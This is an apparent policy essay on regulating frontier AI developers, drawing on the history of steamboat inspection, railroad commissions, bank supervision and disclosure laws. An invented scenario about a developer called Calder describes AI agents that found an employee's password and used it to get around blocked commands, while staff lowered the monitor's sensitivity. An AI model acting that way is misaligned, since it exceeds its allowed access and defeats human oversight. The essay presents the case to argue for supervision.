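Good rules also needed reliable enforcement. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, and over 1,700 died. The boiler had been poorly repaired. The 1852 Act already required inspections and let inspectors limit passenger numbers on long voyages, but nobody stopped the boat. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law-review note on what this history means for AI, Lindsey (2026) blames corruption and fragmented local enforcement. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a central service with uniform qualifications and extended licensing to captains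 and mates.

The comparison with AI is weakest for the pressure test. A boiler that holds at 165 pounds will very probably hold at 110, and it will change little in a month. No test of a frontier model supports a similar inference, because a new tool, a more inventive user or a later change by the developer can alter what the model does. More encouragingly, Congress adopted a useful test while engineers were still arguing about why boilers exploded. The salaries, the power to question witnesses and the crew's duty to report defects did not depend on the test, and a legislature could copy them for AI developers.

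### The Massachusetts railroad commission

Before 1869, Massachusetts controlled its railroads mainly through the charters that created them. Injured passengers could sue. Overcharged shippers could too, in principle, but the overcharge on one shipment was rarely worth a lawyer's fee. Legislators could change the law but had little independent knowledge of how the companies operated.

In 1869 Massachusetts created a three-member Board of Railroad Commissioners. Its leading figure was Charles Francis Adams Jr., who had made his name exposing fraud at the Erie Railroad. The board could investigate accidents and complaints, demand information from the companies and recommend changes. If a railroad ignored its advice, the board could do little except tell the legislature and the public.

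This was enough to change some practices. In August 1871 an express ran into the back of a stationary train at Revere, north of Boston, and killed 29 people. The board investigated and criticised how the railroad ran its trains. Adams then pressed companies throughout the state to adopt better signalling and the new Westinghouse air brake, which let a driver stop a whole train from the engine. Railroads took up the brake over the following years. Adams also used public letters to press for lower rates, with some success.

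Thomas McCraw, in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), called this a "sunshine commission" and explained why it suited Massachusetts. The state already had most of the railroads it needed, and its established companies cared about local opinion. Adams was an unusually able writer, and he chose disputes in which he could persuade managers that the public's interest was also their own in the long run. If persuasion failed, the legislature could pass a law. Without some of those conditions, publicity alone looks much weaker. For instance, automatic couplers, which spared railway workers from stepping between freight cars, were of little use until most companies had them, and no single state's commission could bring that about. Congress required couplers and power brakes nationwide in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893.

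### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Several western states, unlike Massachusetts, set maximum rates. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders, which left most long-distance traffic without a regulator. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The act required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates and publish them, and it created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which could hear complaints, demand reports and order companies to stop unlawful practices.

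The commission had more formal power than Adams's board but at first achieved less. It needed a court to enforce its orders, and railroads could fight them there for years. In 1897 the Supreme Court decided that the commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. Congress gave it the power to set rates in 1906. In the 2026 policy brief *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, Frazier argues that the move into rate regulation led to decades of confusion and regulatory capture, and compares it unfavourably with the narrow Safety Appliance Act. Congress abolished the commission in 1995.

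So coercive power was not enough to overcome a hostile court, and Adams managed without it. But he worked in a small state on matters that everyone could see. A shipper who thought his rate unfair could compare it with his neighbour's and complain, and newspapers reported collisions. Internal deployment of an AI model has no equivalent of the shipper, because outsiders may not know that the model exists. A commission that relied on complaints would often receive none. AI developers do resemble the Massachusetts railroads in being few, well known and concerned about their reputations. A critical report might well embarrass them into changing something, but somebody would first have to find the facts to put in it.

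### The Bureau of Corporations and Section 6(b)

The Sherman Act of 1890 banned monopolies and restraints of trade, but enforcement depended on lawsuits, and neither prosecutors nor Congress knew much about how the large industrial combinations worked. In 1903, at President Theodore Roosevelt's urging, Congress created the Bureau of Corporations to investigate any company in interstate commerce except the railroads and other carriers that the Interstate Commerce Commission already covered. The bureau could compel testimony and documents, but it could not order a company to change anything. It reported confidentially to the President, who decided how much to publish.

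The Bureau of Corporations' best-known investigation was of Standard Oil. In 1906 the bureau reported that the company shipped oil at secret low rates that its competitors could not get. Railroads withdrew many of these rates once investigators had found them, and the report helped to pass the 1906 law that strengthened the Interstate Commerce Commission. The government sued Standard Oil later that year, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

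In 1906, a judge ruled that the government could not prosecute individual meatpackers who had been legally compelled to give information to the bureau's inquiry, because the law granted witnesses immunity. Congress quickly narrowed the immunity, but the case showed that the way an investigator obtains facts can prevent a prosecutor from using them.

The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 absorbed the Bureau of Corporations into the new commission. Section 6(b) kept the bureau's power to investigate and made it easier to use. Without suspecting a company of anything, the commission can order it to file annual or special reports or to answer specific questions in writing, and can require the answers under oath. Section 6 also lets the commission publish what it learns, except trade secrets and customers' names, when it thinks this serves the public. The decision to publish therefore passed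 from the President to a commission whose members he could not dismiss at will.

Companies resisted the Federal Trade Commission's demands for information. In 1924 the Supreme Court refused to let the commission search through a tobacco company's correspondence without some reason to think it relevant. By 1950 the Court was more accommodating, and held in *United States v. Morton Salt* that an agency may investigate a possible violation "just because it wants assurance that it is not" happening. In the 1970s the commission used Section 6(b) to collect yearly financial figures from several hundred large manufacturers. They sued and lost, but the commission dropped the programme in the 1980s. The law evidently allows continuous reporting, though an agency has to be persistent to keep it going.

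The bureau is a closer precedent for AI than the Massachusetts board, because the facts it wanted were hidden. But every secret rate involved a railroad and an oil company, and both kept records, so investigators could check one company's records against the other's. By contrast, one developer may hold all the evidence about an unreleased model. Written answers under oath would deter outright lies, but would not reveal a danger the developer had never looked for.

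### Large companies and weak courts

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued that regulation replaced much litigation in the United States because it was harder to subvert. In their account, courts could handle disputes among small businesses, but industrialisation produced companies rich enough to subvert them. A railroad facing a large judgment could bribe a judge, lobby for a change in the law, or hire better lawyers and outlast its opponent.

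Their reasoning depends on the size of the penalty. The hypothetical company in the discussion of liability above could spend $60 million to reduce the chance of a disaster by 1.5 percentage points. Under liability it pays only if the disaster happens, so it will take the precaution only if it expects a disaster to cost it at least $4 billion ($60 million divided by 0.015). An inspector who reliably checks for the precaution need only threaten a fine of slightly more than $60 million. Suppose the company could escape any penalty by spending $500 million on lawyers, lobbying or bribes. It would spend that to escape a $4 billion judgment but not to escape the fine, so inspection would work and liability would not. Both would work if escape cost $5 billion, and neither would if it cost $50 million.

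The argument fits the railroads and trusts fairly well but fits steamboats badly, because steamboat owners were too poor to pay damages, let alone corrupt a court. It also requires inspectors to be about as hard to subvert as judges, but the inspectors of 1838 depended on boat owners for their fees. A frontier developer is much more like a railroad than a steamboat owner. It is unlikely to bribe an American judge today, but it can afford long delays, generous settlements and a campaign for immunity.

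Demand for regulation came from industry as well as from victims. Western steamboat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections. Lindsey notes that the largest meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906, once it was clear that taxpayers would pay for it, and inspection also burdened their smaller competitors. Countries also responded to industrialisation differently. According to Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, nineteenth-century France set safety standards for steam boilers, while Britain relied on industrialists to regulate themselves.

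### The Red Flag Acts

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard example used to warn against early rules. It required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle, and it limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. At the time, steam traction engines weighing up to 14 tons were frightening horses and blocking country lanes, and there had been fatal accidents. Railway companies and operators of horse-drawn carriages had also lobbied for restrictions.

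An 1878 amendment to the Act dropped the flag but still required someone to walk ahead. The Act applied to any vehicle not pulled by an animal, so it also covered the much lighter petrol cars that appeared in the 1880s. In 1896 Parliament exempted light cars from the walking requirement and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

Many people have since said that the Acts lost Britain its lead in the car industry. Lindsey repeats the charge but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond the scope of his note. There is some reason to doubt it, since Karl Benz only patented his car in 1886 and the rules therefore held back petrol cars for about ten years, not thirty. Still, the rules had become absurd by then, and they may have discouraged earlier work on steam vehicles.

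The problem was a fixed rule that only Parliament could change. One proposal debated in 1865 would have let the crew decide how far ahead the walker should be. A standing regulator might have exempted light cars as soon as they appeared, though it might also have deferred to the railways and left the rule in place. For AI, the Acts are a better argument against writing detailed technical requirements into a statute than against giving an official the right to ask questions.

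### Three readings of the history

Frazier draws a different conclusion from the same century. He thinks America prospered because it let new technologies spread, dealt with harms once there was evidence of them, and then generalised the rules that worked. As steamboats spread, the cost of sending 100 pounds of freight upriver from New Orleans to Louisville fell from $5.00 in 1815 to 25 cents in 1860. He accepts that thousands of people died, but says nobody can know whether earlier regulation would have left the country better off. Travelling by horse also killed people, and regulation might have sent travellers back to it by raising steamboat fares.

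The 1838 Act did require boiler inspections, so he is partly wrong to say that Congress regulated engineers when it should have regulated boilers, a mistake he compares with today's state laws on AI companions. The inspections failed because the inspectors had no test to apply and took their fees from the owners. His complaint that Congress left a failing law in place for 14 years is stronger. So are his proposals for expiry dates, agreed measures of success and more investment in the government's ability to understand a technology before it writes general rules.

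Lindsey thinks the steamboat Acts show the need for expert, central oversight with detailed standards. In his view, California's SB 1047 repeated the error of the 1838 Act by leaving technical details for officials to settle later. This seems too critical of delegation, because the 1852 Act also left a great deal to inspectors, who could depart from some of its requirements where they judged it safe. It worked better than the 1838 Act because Congress had given inspectors a salary, a usable test and qualified supervisors. Lindsey is more persuasive on the need to revise rules as a technology changes, and to govern how people use it as well as how companies build it, since the *Sultana* needed a limit on passengers as much as a sound boiler.

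Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the old institutions suit AI. In *History's message about regulating AI*, a Brookings essay that predates ChatGPT, he argues that governments once had decades to adapt to a new technology and could assign it to a single purpose-built agency. He thinks AI moves too fast and is used in too many places for that, so oversight has to be quicker and spread throughout government. He also says that successful regulation dealt with a technology's effects, such as railroad rates and worker safety, rather than the tracks and switches themselves.

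The last claim seems to conflict with the Safety Appliance Act, which regulated brakes and couplers, and with a steamboat law that specified the thickness of boiler iron. Wheeler's point about the spread of AI holds for its uses in hospitals, banks and schools, but one agency could still oversee a handful of frontier developers. His later work suggests that he objects mainly to how industrial-era agencies operated. In 2020 he and two co-authors proposed a new agency for digital platforms that would replace slow, detailed rules with codes of conduct, which it would develop with the industry and enforce.

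Frazier and Lindsey reach different conclusions, but both think that officials need technical knowledge before they write rules and must keep revising those rules. They differ over how long to wait for harm. Congress had many steamboat accidents to learn from. Frazier counts 42 explosions between 1825 and 1830, nearly all of them in public view. Frazier's sequence could work tolerably well for AI if accidents are frequent, visible and fairly small. It would work badly if the first serious accident were a catastrophe, or if only the developer could see the warning signs.

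A body with the Bureau of Corporations' power to investigate and publish would be compatible with either view for a while, since it could learn about the technology without setting technical standards. Frazier might reply that the powers of such bodies rarely stay so limited. The ICC began in 1887 without the power to set rates and gained it within twenty years.

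## How a supervising regulator gathers information and acts on it

A supervisor can require a company to answer questions and to make changes, whereas the Bureau of Corporations could only require answers. In 2025, Wills described how this kind of supervision might work for frontier AI.

### How a company comes under supervision

Wills's statute would forbid companies to train large models unless they submit to supervision, so giving officials access to information would be a condition of doing business. Officials could request documents without suspecting wrongdoing. A developer that fought every request, as manufacturers once fought the Federal Trade Commission's, would risk losing its licence.

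If the statute covered only training, a developer that lost its licence could keep running its existing models, including unreleased ones. Covering large-scale use as well would close that gap. A compute threshold also has the weaknesses that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in SB 1047, though a legislature could replace it with their spending test without changing the rest of the scheme.

### What supervisors see

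Developers first file regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors then ask for more about whatever worries them, and can read documents, interview staff and sit in on internal meetings. Anderljung and colleagues had already called for registration and reporting in 2023, so that regulators could see some of what developers were doing. Wills goes further by having supervisors choose each question after reading the previous answer, which makes it harder for a company to prepare flattering answers than it would be with a standard form.

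*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises most of the largest financial companies in the United States. Each company files regular reports, and the bank's teams can request anything else it produces. They particularly want the reports that managers write for the board, because these show what the decision-makers knew. They also meet managers regularly and ask several of them the same question, typically one like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble.

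If something looks wrong, the team informally takes a closer look at that issue by holding longer meetings, making special data requests and checking individual transactions. It can also open a formal examination, which has a written scope, a closing meeting and a report to the company. Examinations are slow to start, so teams often prefer the informal approach. In 2014, staff working on the largest companies spent roughly 60% of their time on routine monitoring and miscellaneous work, 11% on informal closer looks, 13% on examinations of single companies and 16% on exercises that compared several companies.

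The teams receive more than they can read, so they concentrate on what has changed since the last report. A regulator supervising AI developers would have this problem to a much greater degree, because a developer's agents may produce millions of pages of logs. Officials would have to rely on the company's own monitoring software to pick out the pages worth reading. They could check samples, but the company would still have designed the software that makes the selection.

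Bank supervisors leave banks to manage their own risks. They mainly judge whether a bank can identify and control those risks, and only sometimes test the underlying data. An AI supervisor would similarly ask how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, who can overrule the people running the tests, and what happened the last time someone overruled them. The supervisor might repeat a test if its result was surprising.

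### Continuous attention and dedicated staff

Wills's basic definition allows a supervisor to visit once a year or divide its time among fifty companies. A more intensive version adds a team that works on only one company and a steady flow of information between formal reviews. Bank supervisors had to learn the value of that steady flow. According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), for many years they judged a bank largely by an annual examination of its loans on a particular date. They began to move towards a more forward-looking approach in the early 1990s because financial products were changing too fast for the old one.

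The case for continuous supervision is probably stronger for AI developers. A developer can give an agent new permissions in an afternoon, and that change may matter more than a new product release. An annual examination would be unlikely to coincide with it.

Staff dedicated to one company learn how it works and whom to ask. In New York, a senior officer leads each team and deals with the company's chief executive and board. Other members follow the company's finances, main businesses or internal governance, and specialists in particular risks join them for long periods. Before 2011, the risk specialists moved from bank to bank as projects came up. After a reorganisation that drew on lessons from the financial crisis, the share who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one company rose from under 5% to over 30%.

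The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and posts resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, normally at least two per site. The plant's owner must give them office space and the same access as its own employees, and staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. Posting inspectors on site makes sense for a plant because they can notice a leaking valve or a tired operator by walking around.

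Stationing supervisors at an AI company would probably achieve less than stationing them at a bank, because most of the evidence is on computers. In 2014, the New York Fed was moving its own teams from the banks to its offices, partly to keep them independent. Staff on the largest companies spent about 55% of their hours on site that year, down from around 90% over the previous decade. To protect their independence, the Fed also limits team members to five years with one company, barring special circumstances. An AI supervisor might still do its most sensitive work at the developer's premises, where officials can examine a model without taking a copy away, since Wills warns that supervisors holding company secrets would attract hackers.

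### From advice to loss of licence

Supervisors rarely begin with a penalty. Wills expects them to start by passing good safety practices from one developer to another, and to use stronger measures only if they find serious risks. Bank supervisors have a similar range of responses.

| Step | Large US bank | Frontier developer under Wills's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A comment in a meeting or letter | Informal guidance, including practices that work elsewhere |
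| Required change | A confidential "matter requiring attention", usually with a timetable | Changes to company practices or to a system |
| Restriction | Limits on growth, dividends or mergers | A delay to a deployment |
| Severest action | A public order or a fine | Loss of licence |

Most bank cases end at the second step. The bank writes a plan, and the supervisors approve it and check the bank's progress. If the bank delays, they can make the dispute public or restrict its business. Managers know this, so they usually answer even a polite letter.

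A regulator's harshest sanction has to be believable, and loss of licence might not be. A government that closed a large AI developer would cut off every business and public service that relied on its models, so the developer might reasonably expect officials to back down. A threat to restrict the developer is easier to believe. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until it fixed failings that had come to light after employees opened accounts without customers' permission. The limit lasted until 2025 and was expensive for the bank, but customers could still use their accounts. An AI supervisor could similarly cap the computing power a developer used for new training, or confine a new model to low-risk work.

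### An invented quarter

Suppose a regulator assigns 20 supervisors to a developer called Calder, whose licence covers both training models and using them internally. Every Monday, Calder sends the supervisors a list of its large training runs, the models its staff are using, what each model may do without human approval, and how often its monitoring software has flagged an AI agent for breaking a rule. It also reports test results and security incidents each month.

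For the first four weeks of the quarter, the software flags about 40 actions a week. In week five it flags six, although Calder's staff are using agents twice as much. When the supervisors ask why, the head of safety says the latest model is better behaved, and an engineer mentions that his team made the monitor less sensitive because the alerts were slowing everyone down. The supervisors request the logs and have Calder rerun the monitor on them at its old settings, which produces 85 alerts for the week. In most of these an agent had only retried a blocked command, but in three it had found an employee's password and used it to get around the block.

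In week seven, Calder gives notice that an unreleased model will start writing code for its training systems in week nine. The supervisors respond with an order rather than advice. Calder must restore the old monitor settings, remove the agents' access to passwords, and have an engineer approve every change the model makes to the training code. Until then, its staff may use the new model only for other work. Calder complains that its competitors face no such order, but the supervisors' superiors review the decision and uphold it. Calder finishes the changes in week ten. The supervisors test them, and the model starts writing the code in week eleven, two weeks late.

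The quarterly summary that SB 53 requires might not have arrived until after the model was in use, and Calder would have decided whether to mention the monitor's settings. Supervision worked better here because officials had two inconsistent figures and the right to ask why they differed. They would have learned nothing if Calder had reported a false number of alerts or had never built a monitor.

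Nobody would know afterwards whether the order had prevented an accident. The three agents might never have done any damage, in which case Calder would have lost two weeks for nothing. If a supervisor often issued such orders, observers would call it prudent or obstructive depending mainly on what they already believed about the risk.

### How many supervisors this would take

At the Federal Reserve's 2014 ratio of 15 to 20 people for each of the most important banks, five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors. Eisenbach and colleagues give figures for 12 large companies that the New York Fed supervised, some of them insurers or foreign banks. On average, each company had a dedicated team of 12 and another nine risk specialists. That is about 20 people per company, so the upper end of the range looks more realistic. The dedicated teams ranged from eight to 21 people, not counting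 the specialists.

These figures don't include managers, lawyers, trainers and the analysts who compare companies. If an AI regulator needed one such person for every two supervisors, it would employ roughly 110 to 150 people in total. At an assumed $300,000 per person, including overheads, a staff of 150 would cost $45 million a year.

Britain's AI Security Institute is about the right size for a supervisor but has a different job. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, who tested models and did safety research, mostly with access that companies gave voluntarily. Supervising five developers would occupy nearly all of those staff. The institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, enough for about 33 people at the same assumed cost per person.

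Hiring would be harder than finding the money. Wills admits that governments often won't match the industry's salaries, and hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract people anyway. Not every supervisor has to be a leading AI researcher, just as many bank supervisors could not run a trading desk. But each team would need someone who can tell when a technical answer makes no sense, and developers want to hire those people too.

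### What more supervision did to banks

It is difficult to tell whether supervision works because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would show that heavily supervised banks were riskier. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020, *Journal of Finance*) found a way to avoid this problem, and the 2019 revision of their working paper gives the method and figures in detail.

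The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, with boundaries that date from 1913, and each district's reserve bank assigns its own supervisors. At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank would therefore have ranked near the top in St Louis and much lower in New York. A study of confidential records of supervisors' hours from 2006 to 2014 found that roughly the five largest banks in a district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and safety rating would predict.

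They then matched each top bank with two similar banks that were not at the top of their own districts, and compared the results from 1991 to 2014. The top banks' share of loans in serious arrears was about 25% lower, though this difference was only weakly significant, and their earnings were about 40% less volatile. The gap was widest when the industry was doing badly, which is when a bank failure does the most harm to others. Profits were about the same, and the top banks grew slightly faster, if anything.

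The closely supervised banks had better loans than their peers, even though the two groups had nearly the same official ratios of capital and risk-weighted assets, which the main rules use to measure safety. This is fairly good evidence that supervisors added something the fixed rules had missed.

The study can't show what the supervisors did. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors' attention gave a bank's own risk managers more influence, or spread good practice from one bank to another. They also concede that top banks may differ from their matches in ways the data didn't capture, such as the strength of local competition. All three worked at the New York Fed, which is itself a supervisor. Some other research they cite supports their findings, since banks took more risk and earned less after nearby supervisory offices closed. But several older studies found that tougher supervisory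 standards slowed lending.

The paper's comparison left out the very largest banks because no similar bank received less attention. The largest top bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. Bank failures were also too rare to study. The paper therefore shows that more supervision probably made medium-sized and large banks steadier, but not that it prevents a disaster at a giant company, which is what people want it to do for AI.

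### Supervising without an agreed measure of risk

The banking study also had a clear measure of bad lending, loans in arrears, and after three downturns the researchers could see which banks had lent badly. Frontier AI has no comparable measure. Calder's supervisors could count flagged actions, but Calder could change the count by adjusting the monitor, and nobody knows how many flagged actions correspond to a given chance of disaster.

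If supervision works mainly by strengthening a company's own risk managers, it might help at an AI developer even without an agreed measure. A safety team that lost an argument with the product team could tell the supervisor. This seems plausible to me, but it is only a hypothesis, and with five developers nobody could test it the way Hirtle and colleagues tested it on banks.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles because knowledge in the field is not yet settled. A principle might say that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but enforcing them means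 judging each case. The paper therefore recommends that regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and that the government build up its expertise quickly. More of the principles would become rules as people learned what worked.

Some requirements could be rules from the start. A regulator can set a deadline for reporting serious incidents, for example, without a theory of how AI systems fail. Writing a rule for Calder's monitor is harder, because one that fixed its sensitivity would soon be obsolete. But a principle that developers must be able to detect misbehaving agents would still apply after Calder replaced the software.

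The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. Most are easy to accept, such as that the risks are poorly understood and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The most doubtful is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This may well be true, since it is often easier to find flaws in someone else's plan than to write a plan. But the assumptions also include that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and an official in that position may approve whatever the company explains most confidently. Supervision would improve access fairly quickly, but expertise would take longer to build.

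Bank supervisors have moved from inspecting loans towards judging how a bank manages risk. They kept their capital rules, so they could still rely on fixed requirements when a bank disputed their judgement. An AI supervisor working from principles alone would have less to cite, and a developer could more easily dispute its judgement.

### Does frontier AI meet Wills's test?

The first of the three conditions in Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that no other kind of regulation would work, is the hardest to establish because governments have barely tried the alternatives. Ball argues that frontier development is already fairly visible to the law because so few firms do it, and he would rely on private oversight bodies under government authority. A reporting duty is another option, but it covers only what the law defines as reportable. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates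 AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving the software-package service RubyGems, perhaps partly because the scope of the European duty is uncertain. A supervisor could have asked about the incident without settling whether the duty covered it. LawAI proposes a more modest remedy, which is to read the duty more broadly and strengthen incentives to report voluntarily. Wills's first condition seems easiest to meet for internal deployment, where outsiders may not know that there is anything to report, and harder to meet for products that anyone can test.

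The second condition, that the aim outweighs the dangers of giving officials discretion, depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. A regulator costing $45 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.45 percentage points. But salaries are the smallest part of the cost. Suppose needless delays cost each of five developers $500 million a year. The total cost would then be about $2.5 billion, and the regulator would have to cut the chance of that disaster by about 25 points, which is implausible. If the disaster would instead cost $5 trillion, a cut of about 0.05 points would be enough. Someone who considers catastrophes on that scale fanciful should therefore oppose giving supervisors broad powers to delay, even if they think the supervisors' salaries are worth paying.

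The banking study gives some reason for optimism about the third condition, that supervision could succeed. The lack of a measure of risk, the shortage of expert staff, and the danger that supervisors grow too close to the companies they watch are reasons for doubt.

Wills applies his test to supervision as a whole, but access to information passes it more easily than the power to stop a deployment. Access burdens developers relatively little if officials can keep secrets. An unnecessary question wastes an afternoon, while a mistaken order to stop a deployment might hold back a useful model for months. Wills expects supervisors to watch and learn before they intervene much. A legislature that shared his doubts about discretion could write that sequence into the statute, granting access at once and letting the power to delay internal or public use expire unless legislators voted to renew it.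 Supervisors would be weaker in the meantime, and a company like Calder could ignore their advice in week seven.

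## When mandatory disclosure changes what companies do

A legislature that distrusts official discretion can require developers to publish information about their safety practices and leave customers, investors and the public to respond. Disclosure costs less than supervision, needs few officials and gives none of them the power to delay a useful model. But disclosure makes a company safer only if somebody reads the information and responds in a way the company cares about.

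### From publication to response

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how disclosure laws change company behaviour. (This is the economist David Weil, not Gabriel Weil, who wrote on liability.) A law makes a company publish new information. Customers, investors or neighbours notice it, understand it and change what they do. The company's managers then notice that change, work out what caused it and decide that improving is worth the cost.

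Any of these steps can fail. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and many could not easily find another job anyway. Some shoppers used nutrition labels to choose low-fat foods that were high in calories. When customers start to avoid cars that roll over, a carmaker needs three or four years to design a safer one.

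A company may also respond before its disclosures are published. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic cuts in pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out, because they could guess that the figures would look bad.

Fung and colleagues graded eight American disclosure laws. They rated the laws on company accounts, mortgage lending and restaurant hygiene as highly effective, and those on nutrition, toxic emissions and workplace chemicals as moderately effective. Laws on medical errors and plant closures achieved little. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil extended the analysis to eighteen policies and found that such laws often fail or backfire.

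Medical errors are the most worrying precedent for AI. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. But it can take an expert to tell an error from an unavoidable complication, few people witness one, and hospitals that feared lawsuits had good reason to disclose little. Patients mostly kept asking their doctors and families where to go. After New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards on heart surgery, surgeons operated on more of the healthier patients, who are less likely to worsen a surgeon's record.

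### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a grade from their hygiene inspections, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

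*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before grades were introduced, a restaurant's sales were unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B, and average scores rose by about 5%. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

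Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since that last result, which officials or commentators cited in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) could identify in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They had wanted to build on the result with a trial in Seattle, but when they collected more data, including 26 years of hospital records instead of five, they no longer found the effect.

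The explanation seems to be a salmonella outbreak, one of the largest in the state's history, which struck Southern California in the years before the grades and was dying down as they appeared. It came mainly from contamination at a single large egg ranch. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people in 1998, while the rate in Los Angeles fell from 20.0 to 16.1. Ho and colleagues also reran the original method as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades, and found about the same "effect" there.

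Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stand by their conclusion. They concede that the fall in Los Angeles is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. This is possible, since many restaurants belong to chains, but the eggs are a better explanation. It would be odd for the spillover in Orange County to be larger than the effect in Los Angeles, and illness had been falling in both counties since before 1998.

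Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on sales and hygiene scores, so diners and managers probably did respond to the grades. But nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill. Part of the rise in scores may reflect more lenient grading, since the Transparency Policy Project reports grade inflation in San Diego and some evidence that inspectors became more lenient. Fung and colleagues relied on Jin and Leslie when they gave restaurant grades their top rating, so that rating now looks too generous.

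How information is presented seems to matter. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

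### Toxic chemicals and mortgages

In 1986, after a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, Congress made American manufacturers report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical every factory released. The figures go into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases fell by nearly half.

The public had little to do with the cuts in emissions. Share prices of the heaviest polluters dipped when the first figures appeared, but Fung and colleagues found hardly any lasting response from investors, employees or home buyers. Congress and federal regulators were much more interested in the figures, because they had wanted stricter rules on toxic chemicals for years but had lacked reliable data. New rules followed, and companies that expected more of them had a reason to cut emissions early.

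The actual fall in emissions is harder to determine because companies estimate their own. Some changed how they made their estimates, and others switched to unlisted chemicals that may have been more harmful. Large falls in reported air emissions did not always show up in readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's own pollution monitors.

Researchers have also used Benford's law to look for invented numbers. Under this law, about 30% of the figures in many large collections of real data begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The inventory as a whole fits this pattern, but reports on lead and nitric acid did not. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* that the lead figures later became more accurate, which they called a puzzle. None of these tests would catch a company that halved every true figure,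 since the halved figures would still follow Benford's law. Companies can also report more pollution than they emit. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland that appeared in the self-reported data, and it turned out not to exist.

Mortgage disclosure worked through officials as well. American banks have had to publish data on their home loans since 1975, including the race and income of borrowers since 1989. Advocacy groups used the data to press particular banks, and regulators considered it when a bank applied to merge. Banks tended to improve their lending in poorer areas shortly before they applied. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law-review article based on case studies, similarly concludes that pollution disclosure rules work best when backed by legal consequences, and that persuasion and market pressure do little.

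### Company accounts

Investors can use disclosures much better than diners or patients can. Company accounts follow a standard format, auditors check them, professional analysts interpret them, and an investor who dislikes what they show can sell within seconds. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues add in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that shareholders can sue over false statements, and they question how much of the success of financial reporting is due to disclosure itself.

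Economists have long argued over whether mandatory disclosure adds anything, since a company that wants to raise money has reason to publish its accounts anyway. George Stigler argued in 1964 that federal disclosure rules had done little for buyers of new shares. That year Congress extended the rules for companies listed on stock exchanges to larger firms whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers), which created a good test. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared these firms with listed companies that the rules already covered. Between the proposal of the extension and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected firms returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than the comparison would predict.

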